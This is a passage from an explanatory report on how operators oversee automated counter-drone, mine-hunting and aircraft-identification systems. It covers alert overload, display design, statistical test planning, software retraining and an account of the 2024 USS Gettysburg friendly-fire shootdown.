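Planners should use slow times as well as typical ones. If the call usually takes 40 seconds but takes 70 one time in ten, the 25-second margin disappears in those cases. A drone that turns or speeds up can also use up the margin.

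### When alerts arrive faster than operators can check them

A time budget for one drone is valid only if the operator is free when the alert arrives. If 12 alerts arrive in five minutes and each takes 40 seconds for a first decision, the operator has 480 seconds of work to do in 300 seconds, even with any fuller investigation left for later.

If the alerts arrive 25 seconds apart and the operator takes them in order, each waits 15 seconds longer than the one before. The third waits 30 seconds, which is more than the 25 seconds to spare for a drone detected at 2 kilometres. The eighth waits 105 seconds, so if a drone had triggered that alert, it would arrive before the operator looked at the alert. Sorting the queue by expected arrival time would help the most urgent cases, but it wouldn't reduce the total work.

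A daily average can hide a burst of alarms. Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with such bursts for decades. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares recommended alarm rates with those found in industry. The recommended average is 144 a day, with a peak of 10 in ten minutes, but the peaks found ranged from 180 in some industries to 350 in power generation. The example airport's 105 alarms a day would be within the recommended average, but its burst of 12 in five minutes is more than twice the recommended peak rate. These limits are only a rough guide because plant alarms and drone alerts involve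 different work.

A workload that fills all of an operator's time is also too heavy. In one simulation, US Navy personnel supervised several missiles in flight, and their performance fell markedly when they had 16 at once. The results suggested that people do much worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. At 40 seconds an alert, an operator can handle five alerts in five minutes without exceeding that limit. Splitting the 12 alerts between two operators would still keep each of them busy for 80% of the time, which is above the limit.

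Grouping alerts can reduce the work with fewer resources. If four objects caused the 12 alerts and the software combines the alerts for each object, the operator has 160 seconds of work and is busy 53% of the time. But if the software wrongly groups two drones together, the operator may miss one of them. The display should therefore show how many tracks each group contains and let the operator open the group to see them.

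### What to put on the screen

Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, describe what helped operators in trials of systems from several makers. They anonymised the trials and report design findings without effect sizes. A buyer can therefore use the paper to find features to try, but not to estimate how many seconds each would save or how many mistakes it would prevent.

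They recommend a display with three layers. The map, tracks, protected zones and alerts are always visible. Camera, radar and radio panels open when the operator needs them, and logs and settings are in the third layer, further back.

The main view should show how uncertain each position is and how old the data are. An ellipse can mark the area where the object probably is, and a fading halo can show that the system hasn't detected it recently. A drone flying at 20 metres a second may be 200 metres from its symbol 10 seconds after it was last detected. According to Doroftei and colleagues, operators found such marks easier to interpret than numbers in a hidden field.

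Small bars beside a fused label can show how much each sensor contributed to it. For instance, an operator can see that a "drone" label depends almost entirely on the radar. Even when two bars are long, a large bird may have fooled both sensors. Doroftei and colleagues recommend that when software changes a label, it briefly show which sensor or feature caused the change.

One action, such as clicking on a track, should turn the camera towards the object and open the relevant sensor panel. Every high-priority alert should include the latest camera picture, a short history of the track and any radio identification, so that the operator doesn't have to search through several windows. Because this makes the selected evidence much easier to reach than everything else, the alert should also link to the full recordings.

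An alert should show both how serious the threat would be and how confident the system is. Doroftei and colleagues advise grouping alerts that arrive close together, limiting repeats from the same track and keeping minor or doubtful alerts unobtrusive. However, a faint track on the approach path may be both doubtful and serious. Making its alert unobtrusive has much the same effect as raising the alarm threshold, so the people who approve the threshold should also approve the settings for unobtrusive alerts.

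A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds, available without leaving the main view, helped operators catch near misses and recover a track after something had blocked the sensor's view. An object flying at 20 metres a second covers 300 to 600 metres in that time, which may be enough to spot that a drone and a gull have swapped labels. A thin timeline for each track can show when the system detected and lost the object, which helps someone returning from an interruption.

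When an operator dismisses an alert, the system should log the reason. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the operator recognised a gull or was clearing a long queue.

Wind, visibility and radio congestion should appear beside the map, so the operator knows when to distrust an empty screen. When many tracks appear at once, the display should cluster the less important ones and keep the labels of the most important steady. Keyboard shortcuts help when an operator under pressure can't place the pointer accurately.

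Doroftei and colleagues also propose measures for comparing displays:

| Measure | What it records | How a poor system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From the alert to the operator's acknowledgement | Operators click before reading |
| Time to camera tracking | From selecting a track to seeing the object on camera | The camera quickly shows the wrong object |
| Time to verification | From the alert to a verdict of harmless or threat | Operators accept the software's label |
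| False alarm rate | How well the display and alert rules prevent overload | The rules suppress real threats too |
| Continuity under load | Number of tracks the display handles before it slows down | It hides most of the tracks |

The right-hand column gives a reason to combine these figures with a count of the mistakes operators catch and miss. Three of the five measures reward speed, so a buyer who relied on them alone might choose the display that encourages the least checking.

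### The dispute over speed

Some developers and military writers want more automation because operators can't keep up with many drones at once. Oleg Vornik, chief executive of DroneShield, argues in *Is C-UAS Neglecting AI?* that an operator has a reasonable chance against one or two drones, but a dozen or a hundred could overwhelm even a well-trained operator. His company sells counter-drone systems, and he gives no data.

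Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview sponsored by the manufacturer L3Harris, argues that much of the workload comes from poor design, such as ten alerts for one object. The company would automate the work up to the alert and leave authorisation and the response to people.

Grigoraș and Mușat (2025) go further in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*. They would keep a person in charge of identifying hostile drones, then let software choose and carry out the response. They call the automated stage "completely free of human error" but offer no measurements. Human errors in designing the software or identifying the drone would remain.

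Their proposal also doesn't remove the bottleneck. If 12 drones appear together 2 kilometres away and each takes 10 seconds to point the camera at and 20 seconds to check, one operator with one camera can check three before the rest arrive. Somebody has to add cameras and operators, let software identify the others, or let one decision cover the whole group. A group decision is reasonable only if the objects are alike, and a police drone flying nearby could end up in the same group.

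The strongest evidence for the developers' position comes from workload experiments such as the missile simulation, not from their own articles. Studies of air traffic controllers found a similar decline when controllers handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. In another simulation, one operator supervised four unmanned aircraft with different degrees of automation. Software that acted unless the operator vetoed it had the best average results on several measures, but it also led to more mistaken attacks on friendly targets.

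Critics reply that faster systems reduce human approval to a formality. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, on the war in Ukraine, describes safeguards that remain only in name once there are more targets than an operator can review. Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that decades of automation had gradually weakened human control over particular uses of force. Their qualitative evidence can't show how much of that weakening was due to speed.

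Two experiments tested time pressure more directly. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people assessed tissue images with AI advice. Their average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, while their confidence barely changed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people use advice less appropriately and slightly reduced their accuracy. Both effects were in the direction critics expect, but neither was large enough to show that a hurried approval is worthless.

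In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that cannot wait that long, such as those against incoming shells.

The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds couldn't form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and additional time improved understanding noticeably up to about seven seconds. The article also cites research in which position updates that arrived ten seconds late made it harder to identify forces in combat. That finding concerns delayed data, so it doesn't show that ten seconds of thinking would be too long.

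Unlike a driver, who can look at the road, an operator may have only a symbol and a score. In the airport time budget, pointing the camera alone takes more than five seconds. The article also puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds for the British Tornado shot down in 2003. Bode and Watts say the Patriot crew had about a minute, which still wasn't enough to catch the error. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley attributes this shootdown and that of an American F-18 to a complex mix of human and machine failures, which a minimum delay alone would not have fixed.

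The case for automation is strongest for time-consuming work that requires little judgement, such as merging duplicate alerts, pointing cameras and drafting messages. It is much weaker for the check itself. Automating the routine work can give an operator at an airport more time for the check, but no display can create enough time for it on a ship under missile attack.

A control room can look for signs that operators are approving recommendations out of habit, but the approval rate alone won't reveal it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that this rate rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Suppose operators approve 98% of the software's recommendations and never reject a correct one. The software might be right 98% of the time, with operators catching every error, or right only 90%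 of the time, with operators catching one error in five. The paper recommends counting rejections and recording the reasons for them. Telling these two cases apart also requires checking a sample of approved recommendations.

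## Testing the machine and its operators together

Checking approved recommendations finds errors only after a system is in service. Testers can find many of these errors earlier by flying drones or laying dummy mines themselves. The test has to include the operators and run long enough that a good result is unlikely to be luck.

### Choosing the objects, conditions and sites

The plan begins with a list of what the system must detect, what it must ignore, and the test conditions. An airport might list small commercial drones, a fixed-wing drone and a home-built drone on an unusual radio frequency as targets, and gulls, a balloon and a police helicopter as things to ignore, by day and night, in clear air and in rain. Each entry should be precise enough for another team to repeat the test. For example, a sample script in *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European standards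 committee CEN, gives the drone's model and serial number, height (100 metres), speed (20 metres a second) and route file.

Site conditions can determine a test's result. Insurance Journal reported that in the airport trials behind the FAA's 2018 letter, crowded radio frequencies made drones' control signals harder to detect than the agency had expected, and sometimes impossible to detect. A test in an empty field would not have revealed that problem. Manufacturers' data sheets are little help because, according to CEN, they generally don't mention the weather during the manufacturers' tests.

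Testers should use places, days and, where possible, drone models that the supplier did not use for training or tuning. Sonar researchers took a similar approach when they tested networks on an unfamiliar seabed. An airport that will use the system at only one site can let the supplier tune it there, but the test flights need different days and routes from those used for tuning. The supplier should state in writing where and when it collected its training data, since a buyer can't work that out from the finished software.

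The testers also need to know where each drone really was. Wind pushes drones off their planned routes, so CEN advises fitting every drone with the same model of GPS logger and comparing the system's tracks with the logs. The loggers and the system need a shared clock, as fused sensors do.

### Software alone, operators alone and both together

Testers can record the approaches once and replay them in several arrangements. In one, the software works alone, and in another, operators see the sensor displays without any labels. Operators and software then work together, first with everything functioning and later with a sensor missing or giving wrong readings. No operator should see the same approach twice, so testers divide the operators into groups and rotate the recordings among them.

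The results below are invented. They cover 100 drone approaches and 100 harmless objects, with 20 seconds allowed for the operator's check.

| Arrangement | Drones caught | Drones caught within 20 seconds | Harmless objects reported as drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 88 | 88 | 12 |
| Operators alone | 80 | 55 | 6 |
| Both together | 93 | 79 | 4 |
| Both, camera switched off | 86 | 70 | 10 |
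| Both, radar misaligned by three degrees | 74 | 51 | 9 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the software and operators together catch five more drones than the software does by itself, but they catch nine fewer within the time allowed. The operators also remove eight of the twelve false alarms, so the airport has a reason to keep them on the task and look for ways to speed up the check. In this example, the misaligned radar is more harmful than the missing camera because it points the camera at empty sky, and operators take the empty picture as proof of a false alarm.

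Testers should record the time from alert to verdict in every trial. They should report the average and a measure of the slow cases, such as the time within which operators settle nine cases in ten. If an operator never reaches a verdict on a drone, that counts as a miss. Leaving these cases out would exclude the hardest ones from the average.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test in which half the alerts are drones will underestimate how often operators miss them. If 5% are drones, as at the example airport, the testers need 1,200 alerts to include 60 drones. At 40 seconds an alert, that is about 13 hours, or 80 minutes for each of ten operators. If the operators miss 12 of the 60, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 32%. The range widens if two or three operators account for most of the misses.

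### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a system misses a share *p* of drones and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which that chance has fallen to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- *p* ≈ 3 / *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

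After 30 flights without a miss, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 flights without a miss, and more if there are any misses.

| Misses in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 |
| 5 | 210 | 1,050 |

A short test that allows no misses can also fail good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 flights without a miss. With 1,050 flights and up to five misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 57%. For either test, both sides should agree on the number of flights beforehand. Otherwise, the supplier can keep asking for another attempt until the system passes.

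Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Three hundred video frames from one flight are closer to one trial than to 300, and flights on the same day share the weather, the light and often the drone. If *m* flights share a day and *r* is the correlation between their results, *n* flights give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With ten flights a day and a correlation of 0.5, 300 flights are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 5.5%. Adding test days lowers this limit more than adding flights on the same day.

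Testers measure false alarms over time rather than per flight. By the same rule, a system that raises none in three days has probably averaged fewer than one a day. But three days without false alarms in May are no evidence of the rate in October, when geese arrive and can trigger them.

### What the European trials could publish

The CEN method came out of COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project. The project's leader, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes (2023) that several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones, and that such claims were "worthless" without a standard test.

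The method, also known as CWA 18150, covers ten scenarios, from prisons and airports to sea borders. The testers mark out an area in which the system must raise an alarm for every drone. Outside it, the system may report a drone but should not raise an alarm. The testers judge the equipment only by its output. They log the weather, radio signals and background noise. CEN also asks for a falconer with at least one bird. Passive sensors can all run during the same flights, but radars have to take turns, so competing radars may be tested in different weather. To test how many drones a system can track, CEN proposes flying at least 20 at once.

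Several of the measures assess how well the system tracks a drone. Suppose a drone spends 100 seconds in the area. The system tracks it for 40 seconds, loses it for 10, then tracks it under a new number for 50. Track completeness is 90%, but the longest unbroken track covers only 50% of the time, and the operator may think there were two drones. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* reports that police pilots also flew some missions without a planned route, to add more erratic movements.

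CEN defines the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, so a buyer can't apply a rate measured in a trial to an airport without correcting for the base rate. The supplier in the earlier example used a different definition, the share of harmless objects flagged. If that supplier's system faced 100 drones and 500 harmless objects in a trial, it would raise about 95 real alarms and 5 false ones, a rate of 5% by CEN's definition. At the example airport, the same system at the same setting would have a rate of about 95% by that definition.

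The method then converts each measure to a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores using weights the user chooses. The weights can reverse a ranking, so a total score is of little use without the weights and the separate results. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for detection and 0.5 for identification, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If detection counts for 80% of the total, the first system ranks higher, by 0.82 to 0.72. If it counts for 40%, the second ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.66.

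The project held trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain. In *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions*, Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024) processed the output of more than 20 systems but kept the results confidential under their agreement with the companies. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* also cites security, because the systems protect critical infrastructure. According to *COURAGEOUS test methods for counter UAS systems*, the maritime trial didn't rank the systems, because its purpose was to try out the method. The public can therefore examine how the tests worked but not any product's results. Publishing anonymous ranges, such as the best and worst track completeness, would have shown buyers how much these systems differ without exposing any one site's weaknesses.

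A successor project, COURAGEOUS², is trying to turn the method into a full standard. In February 2026, the project reported that its new measures still awaited confirmation in a field trial (COURAGEOUS², 2026). According to its *First field trial report* (2026), that trial took place in Greece from 9 to 13 March, with others to follow in Belgium and Spain. The project plans to share information with European police through a restricted portal.

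CEN's method accounts for the operator's presence, but its measures of detection, tracking and identification don't separate the operator's mistakes from the machine's. A buyer who adopts it should add the comparison between software and operators, along with the display measures that the successor project's researchers proposed.

### The American airport tests

Congress ordered the FAA in 2018 to run tests at five airports of equipment that detects or stops drones. Testing began in February 2022, according to the FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. The agency planned to measure baseline performance in Atlantic City for three to four months before a second round elsewhere, HSToday reported. Testing the same equipment at several airports helps separate the effects of the equipment from those of the site.

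Lyons and Patterson (2024) report in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* that a fleet of 42 drones made 14,772 flights, using 13 flight locations and 5 flight patterns. The FAA evaluated 21 detection technologies, of which about 13 (62%) completed the programme. This percentage does not show how many drones the technologies detected. Suppliers failed to finish mainly because of radio-frequency problems or poor performance. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that the FAA was still analysing actual performance when the tests ended.

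Even 14,772 flights are few once testers divide them by condition. If each airport had 13 flight locations, there were 13,650 combinations of airport, drone, location and pattern, or about one flight for each. The FAA can group flights, such as all those by small quadcopters, but only if the drones in a group are about equally hard to detect. It should choose the groups before seeing the results, because almost any system will look good in some group chosen afterwards.

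Lyons and Patterson write that the FAA would use the data to set minimum performance and advise on where to place sensors, but would not choose a best system or approve any supplier. In 2024 the FAA planned to issue minimum standards for detection equipment in 2025 and to continue testing until 2028. An advisory committee had asked for more, including a regularly updated list of approved technologies, according to AAAE's *FAA Releases UAS Detection and Mitigation ARC Report*.

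The agency has since widened the range of test conditions. After tests in Alaska and New Jersey, it announced tests in New Mexico, which it chose for the hot, dry climate (FAA, 2025). It also worked with the Transportation Security Administration on tests in April and July 2026. *TSA Counter Drone Testing* (Jia, 2026) describes the April tests, and *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (Chen, 2026) describes the July tests.

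### The mine-hunting record

In May 2019, the US Navy tested Knifefish near the entrance to Boston harbour. Knifefish is an unmanned underwater vehicle that searches for mines. After each mission, machine-learning software on the ship analyses the vehicle's sensor data. Navy operators completed 12 missions against dummy mines, six in each of two areas. Some of the dummies floated on moorings, and others lay on or under the seabed.

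The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, considered the testing adequate for its limited aims. But DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* criticises the choice of test areas, which resembled those where the developers had trained and tuned the classification software. The office therefore couldn't judge how the system would do in unfamiliar waters. The tests also used the same few types of mine that the developers had used.

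The test also produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from other objects on the seabed. This gap is at least as serious as the use of familiar test areas, because software that labelled every object a mine would have found all the dummies. The test included only 12 missions. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 22%, and hardware failures actually ended two sorties early. DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development and recommended tests in new environments.

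DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, its entry for fiscal 2025, says the navy ran no operational tests that year of the ships and mine-countermeasures package that replaced its old minehunters in the Middle East. The office had too little data on two helicopter-borne systems, a laser that detects mines and a device that destroys them, to determine whether the package was effective. The navy had put both systems into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual operational test, and told the office it did not intend to do the remaining evaluations. In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the ships, together with other mine-hunting units, met the region's requirements.

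The navy did supply data from the systems' use at sea, but DOT&E found them insufficient. Such data can show how often equipment breaks down, but they are poor evidence of how well it detects mines, because nobody knows how many mines were present. Tests with dummy mines avoid this problem because the testers know how many they placed. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, told Military Times (2026) that in such tests in clear water off California, the systems had sometimes reported more mines than were present and sometimes fewer. Mike Sparks, a retired minesweeper commander, told the same outlet that he had once doubted the technology but now expected it to succeed.

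The sonar recorded no data on several hunting missions during crews' final training before deployment, according to a 2025 navy briefing obtained by Hunterbrook Media and reported in its *Demining Hormuz*. An accuracy score would not reveal this failure, and the crews discovered it only when they analysed the missions afterwards. Each mission needed more than four hours of maintenance before launch and an hour and a half afterwards to calibrate the sonar and GPS, so a blank recording wasted most of a day. A crew that overlooked the missing data could have reported unsearched seabed as clear.

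Testers can switch off the recording partway through a mission and time how long the crew takes to notice. A display that shows how much data has arrived in the last minute would help, if the link to the vehicle can carry that much. Crews can also place a known object at the start of the route and stop the mission if the sonar doesn't detect it.

### Retraining in days or minutes

A test result applies to the software version tested, and suppliers now want to change versions much faster. In April 2026, the US Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, a software company, a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* that updating an underwater drone's software to recognise new mines used to take up to six months, and that Domino says it has cut this to days. The company's chief operating officer said drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic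 could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. These update times are the company's figures, and they don't show how many mines the updated software finds.

Lockheed Martin (2026) reports a still shorter time, also a company figure, of under five minutes for each round of retraining SensorMAX. It demonstrated this submarine-hunting software with the navy at the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise, where helicopters dropped sonobuoys and the software analysed the sound. When a new target appeared, operators on the ground labelled its sound, retrained the software and sent a small update to the aircraft in flight. The company describes the cycle as "capture, label, retrain and deploy" and mentions no test between the last two steps.

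Fast retraining is useful because a classifier that has not been trained on a new submarine's sound may miss that submarine all day. But it also spreads mistakes quickly. If an operator had labelled the herring sound as a submarine, every aircraft that received the update would have started reporting herring as submarines. Training a neural network on a new sound can also make it worse at recognising old ones, and the operator who asked for the update has no reason to check for that.

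Testers need to run each update on a library of recordings that nobody uses for training. Suppose the library holds 1,000 recordings, and the new version corrects 12 of the old version's mistakes but makes 4 new ones. The total score improves, but if the new version missed the same type of mine all 4 times, and the old version had found those mines, the navy should still reject the update. Testers therefore need to compare the versions recording by recording.

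This need not take long. Ten computers, each working at ten times playing speed, could process a thousand eight-second recordings in 80 seconds. A larger danger is that repeated testing lets a flawed version pass by chance. A version that misses 1% of targets has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-target test without a miss. If engineers retrain and retest 20 such versions on fresh targets, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. If they reuse the same targets, they gradually fit the software to them. The library therefore needs new recordings regularly, and the log should include every failed attempt.

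Other changes require more than recordings. The table suggests what to retest and who should approve the result.

| Change | What to retest | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| More examples of a known object | Whole library, by type of object | Test team separate from those who trained the update |
| New type of object | Whole library, harmless objects that resemble the new type, and a short trial with operators | Test team and the organisation that runs the system |
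| New sensor, camera setting or site | Field test with known objects | The organisation that runs the system |
| New alarm threshold | Misses and expected alarms a day | The organisations that decide on the response |
| New display or larger workload | Operators' accuracy and time to verify | The organisation that runs the system, after hearing from operators |

SensorMAX is an example of both the second row and the last. Lockheed says it lets a crew handle eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. A crew that did well with four may do worse with eight, and retraining the software won't show this.

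Neither Stone's report nor Lockheed's announcement says who approves an update. The supplier shouldn't approve it alone, and neither should the operator who provided the label. If a crew needs an update during a mission, the mission commander could approve it for that mission only, provided the old version keeps running alongside it. The new version could add contacts, shown in a different colour, but not remove any that the old one reports. This would cause some extra false alarms but no extra misses by the software.

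### Monitoring after release

The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommends continuous testing that extends into training and operations. Domino's software supports part of this by letting the navy monitor how its detection models perform in the field and send out corrections. But field records contain few of the misses, for the same reason that data from real minefields do, so someone has to keep testing the system with known objects.

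An airport could fly its own drone ten times a week, telling air traffic control beforehand but not the operators. Suppose the system and its operators missed 5% of drones in the original test. If their miss rate hasn't changed, they should miss about 2 of the 40 flights over four weeks, and the chance that they miss 5 or more is about 5%. If the airport investigates whenever they miss 5 or more, it will therefore seldom investigate needlessly, and it will have a 92% chance of noticing within four weeks if the miss rate has risen to 20%.

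Each log entry should include the software version, the threshold and every sensor's state. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* lists software and firmware updates among the things that limited its tests, and without version numbers nobody can tell which results still apply. The airport should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. If misses increase after an update, it can then restore that version in minutes instead of waiting for the cause to be found, which may take weeks.

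## Keeping friendly and civilian aircraft from being taken for threats

A fault log helps only if the people on watch know what is in it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. In the week before, a logbook on board recorded an average of eleven faults a day in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the US Navy's redacted investigation. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on duty the night of the shootdown did not know the equipment was failing.

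### How an aircraft shows that it is friendly or civilian

In an IFF exchange, a ship or ground station sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder in the aircraft replies automatically. The station calculates the aircraft's distance from the delay, which is about 0.4 milliseconds at 60 kilometres, and its direction from where the antenna was pointing. Software then assigns the reply to the radar track nearest that position. If the software chooses the wrong track, it gives one aircraft another's identity.

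Civil and military transponders can both report the aircraft's height and a four-digit code that air traffic control assigns for the flight, though a pilot can set any code. Military transponders can also reply to an encrypted signal, called Mode 5 in the current American version, but only if they are loaded with the right secret keys. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of Gettysburg's type, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship's system automatically sends this signal before any missile launch and blocks the launch if the target replies correctly.

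Crews have several other ways to identify an aircraft, and each can fail when the aircraft is harmless.

| Method | What it provides | Why it can fail for a harmless aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | Strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly | Wrong keys, a fault at either end, or software that doesn't display the reply; airliners don't carry it |
| Civil transponder | Flight code and height | Transponder is off or broken, or software attaches the reply to another track |
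| Broadcast position | The aircraft's own report of who and where it is | Equipment is off, or interference with satellite navigation shifts the position |
| Flight plan | Which aircraft should be where, and when | Late departure, diversion or a mistake about time zones |
| Data link | Friendly aircraft's own position and identity on other units' screens | The link is down, or the aircraft hasn't joined it |
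| Radio call | The pilot's answer | Wrong frequency, or a pilot busy with landing |

Every aircraft and ship on Link 16, the American data link, regularly sends its identity and position, so a friendly jet can appear correctly on a cruiser's screen even if the cruiser's own radar has lost it.

### What a missing reply shows

None of these methods identifies an enemy. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the strength of a missing reply as evidence of a threat depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to get one through. Suppose 20 tracks approach a carrier during one night. Of these, 18 are returning jets and 2 are missiles, which never reply.

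| IFF equipment | Friendly jets without a reply | All tracks without a reply | Share of these that are missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, loses 2% of replies | 0.36 | 2.36 | 85% |
| Faulty, loses half of replies | 9 | 11 | 18% |
| Dead | 18 | 20 | 10% |

Silence multiplies the odds of a missile by a likelihood ratio of 50 when the equipment works, 2 when it loses half the replies, and 1 when it is dead. In the last case silence provides no evidence, because every track would be silent. The symbol on the screen looks the same in all three cases, so an operator who doesn't know the state of the equipment can't tell how much weight to give it.

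Even with good equipment, a missing reply to an encrypted identification query only makes it less likely that the aircraft is a friendly military one. Airliners can't reply to these queries either, so the crew still has to rule out civilian traffic by other means.

Several missing signals can also have one cause. Eyer writes that software aboard Gettysburg was holding up encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 position messages and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. He wrote before the navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain, but the same danger exists wherever several signals depend on one computer. If three independent channels each lose a friendly aircraft 5% of the time, all three will lose it in about one case in 8,000. If one computer handles all three and drops them together 5% of the time, all three will lose it in one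 case in 20. A crew that counts the three missing signals as separate pieces of evidence would then be far too confident that the aircraft is a threat.

Military practice differs on what to do about an aircraft that doesn't answer an identification query. According to Eyer, ships in a strike group under attack are expected to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A former US Air Force fighter pilot interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that without a friendly reply, the next step is to identify the aircraft by eye, and that a silent transponder doesn't justify an attack unless the aircraft also shows hostile intent.

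The difference is partly because a fighter pilot can fly closer and look, while a ship facing a missile may have only a minute or two and nobody nearby to check. But the ship's rule works only if friendly aircraft can identify themselves. With the identification equipment dead, as in the table, a crew following the rule strictly would fire at all 18 returning jets.

### The night of 21 December 2024

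The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air and missile defence in the group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg followed on 18 December. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at ships there for more than a year.

On the 21st, the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group. Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. The times below, from Air Force Times and Shukla, are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

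| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | First defensive fighters take off with working data links |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 18:17 | Strike aircraft take off |
| 20:03 | Strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; a radar aircraft tracks eight more incoming threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 comes back |
| 21:51 | Strike aircraft are back on the carrier; some fighters, refuelling jets and the radar aircraft stay up |
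| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 to 23:26 | Gettysburg announces that it is engaging and fires two missiles, about 40 seconds apart |

As the last jets came back to land, the watch on the cruiser Gettysburg was changing over. The crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar, which can injure people and damage equipment at close range, because the ship's helicopter was landing. The IFF system malfunctioned, and so did the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the early-warning aircraft overhead, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

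A track that drops out usually loses its label too. When the cruiser's radar picked up the jets again, they appeared in the system as new objects marked "unknown". People on board thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the watch then took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's landing controllers. Subsonic anti-ship missiles generally fly nearly twice as fast and much closer to the water, so the jet's speed and height should probably have raised doubts. Its crew saw the ship launch a missile and assumed the target was a drone, until the missile turned towards them. Both crew members ejected and survived.

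The second jet was about five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another launch. They accelerated and turned, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor had burned out. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

On the carrier, the strike group's legal officer noticed that what Gettysburg had called a missile was marked with blue symbols, the colour for friendly aircraft. Somebody said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the group's commander, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

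The group worked under "command by negation", in which a ship acts on its own unless a superior countermands it. In the language of automated systems, the commander was on the loop, and silence counted as consent. An order to stop would have had to come within about 40 seconds of the first launch to prevent the second, but the minutes after that could have mattered a great deal for the third jet.

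### Faults, errors and decisions

The cruiser's IFF system sometimes showed an outdated picture, did not always display encrypted replies, and failed to match replies with the tracks that ships and aircraft share through a separate radar network. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which can be true only if electronic and software faults don't count as mechanical. In the published accounts, these systems failed to show that the jets were friendly, but people, not the systems, concluded that they were missiles.

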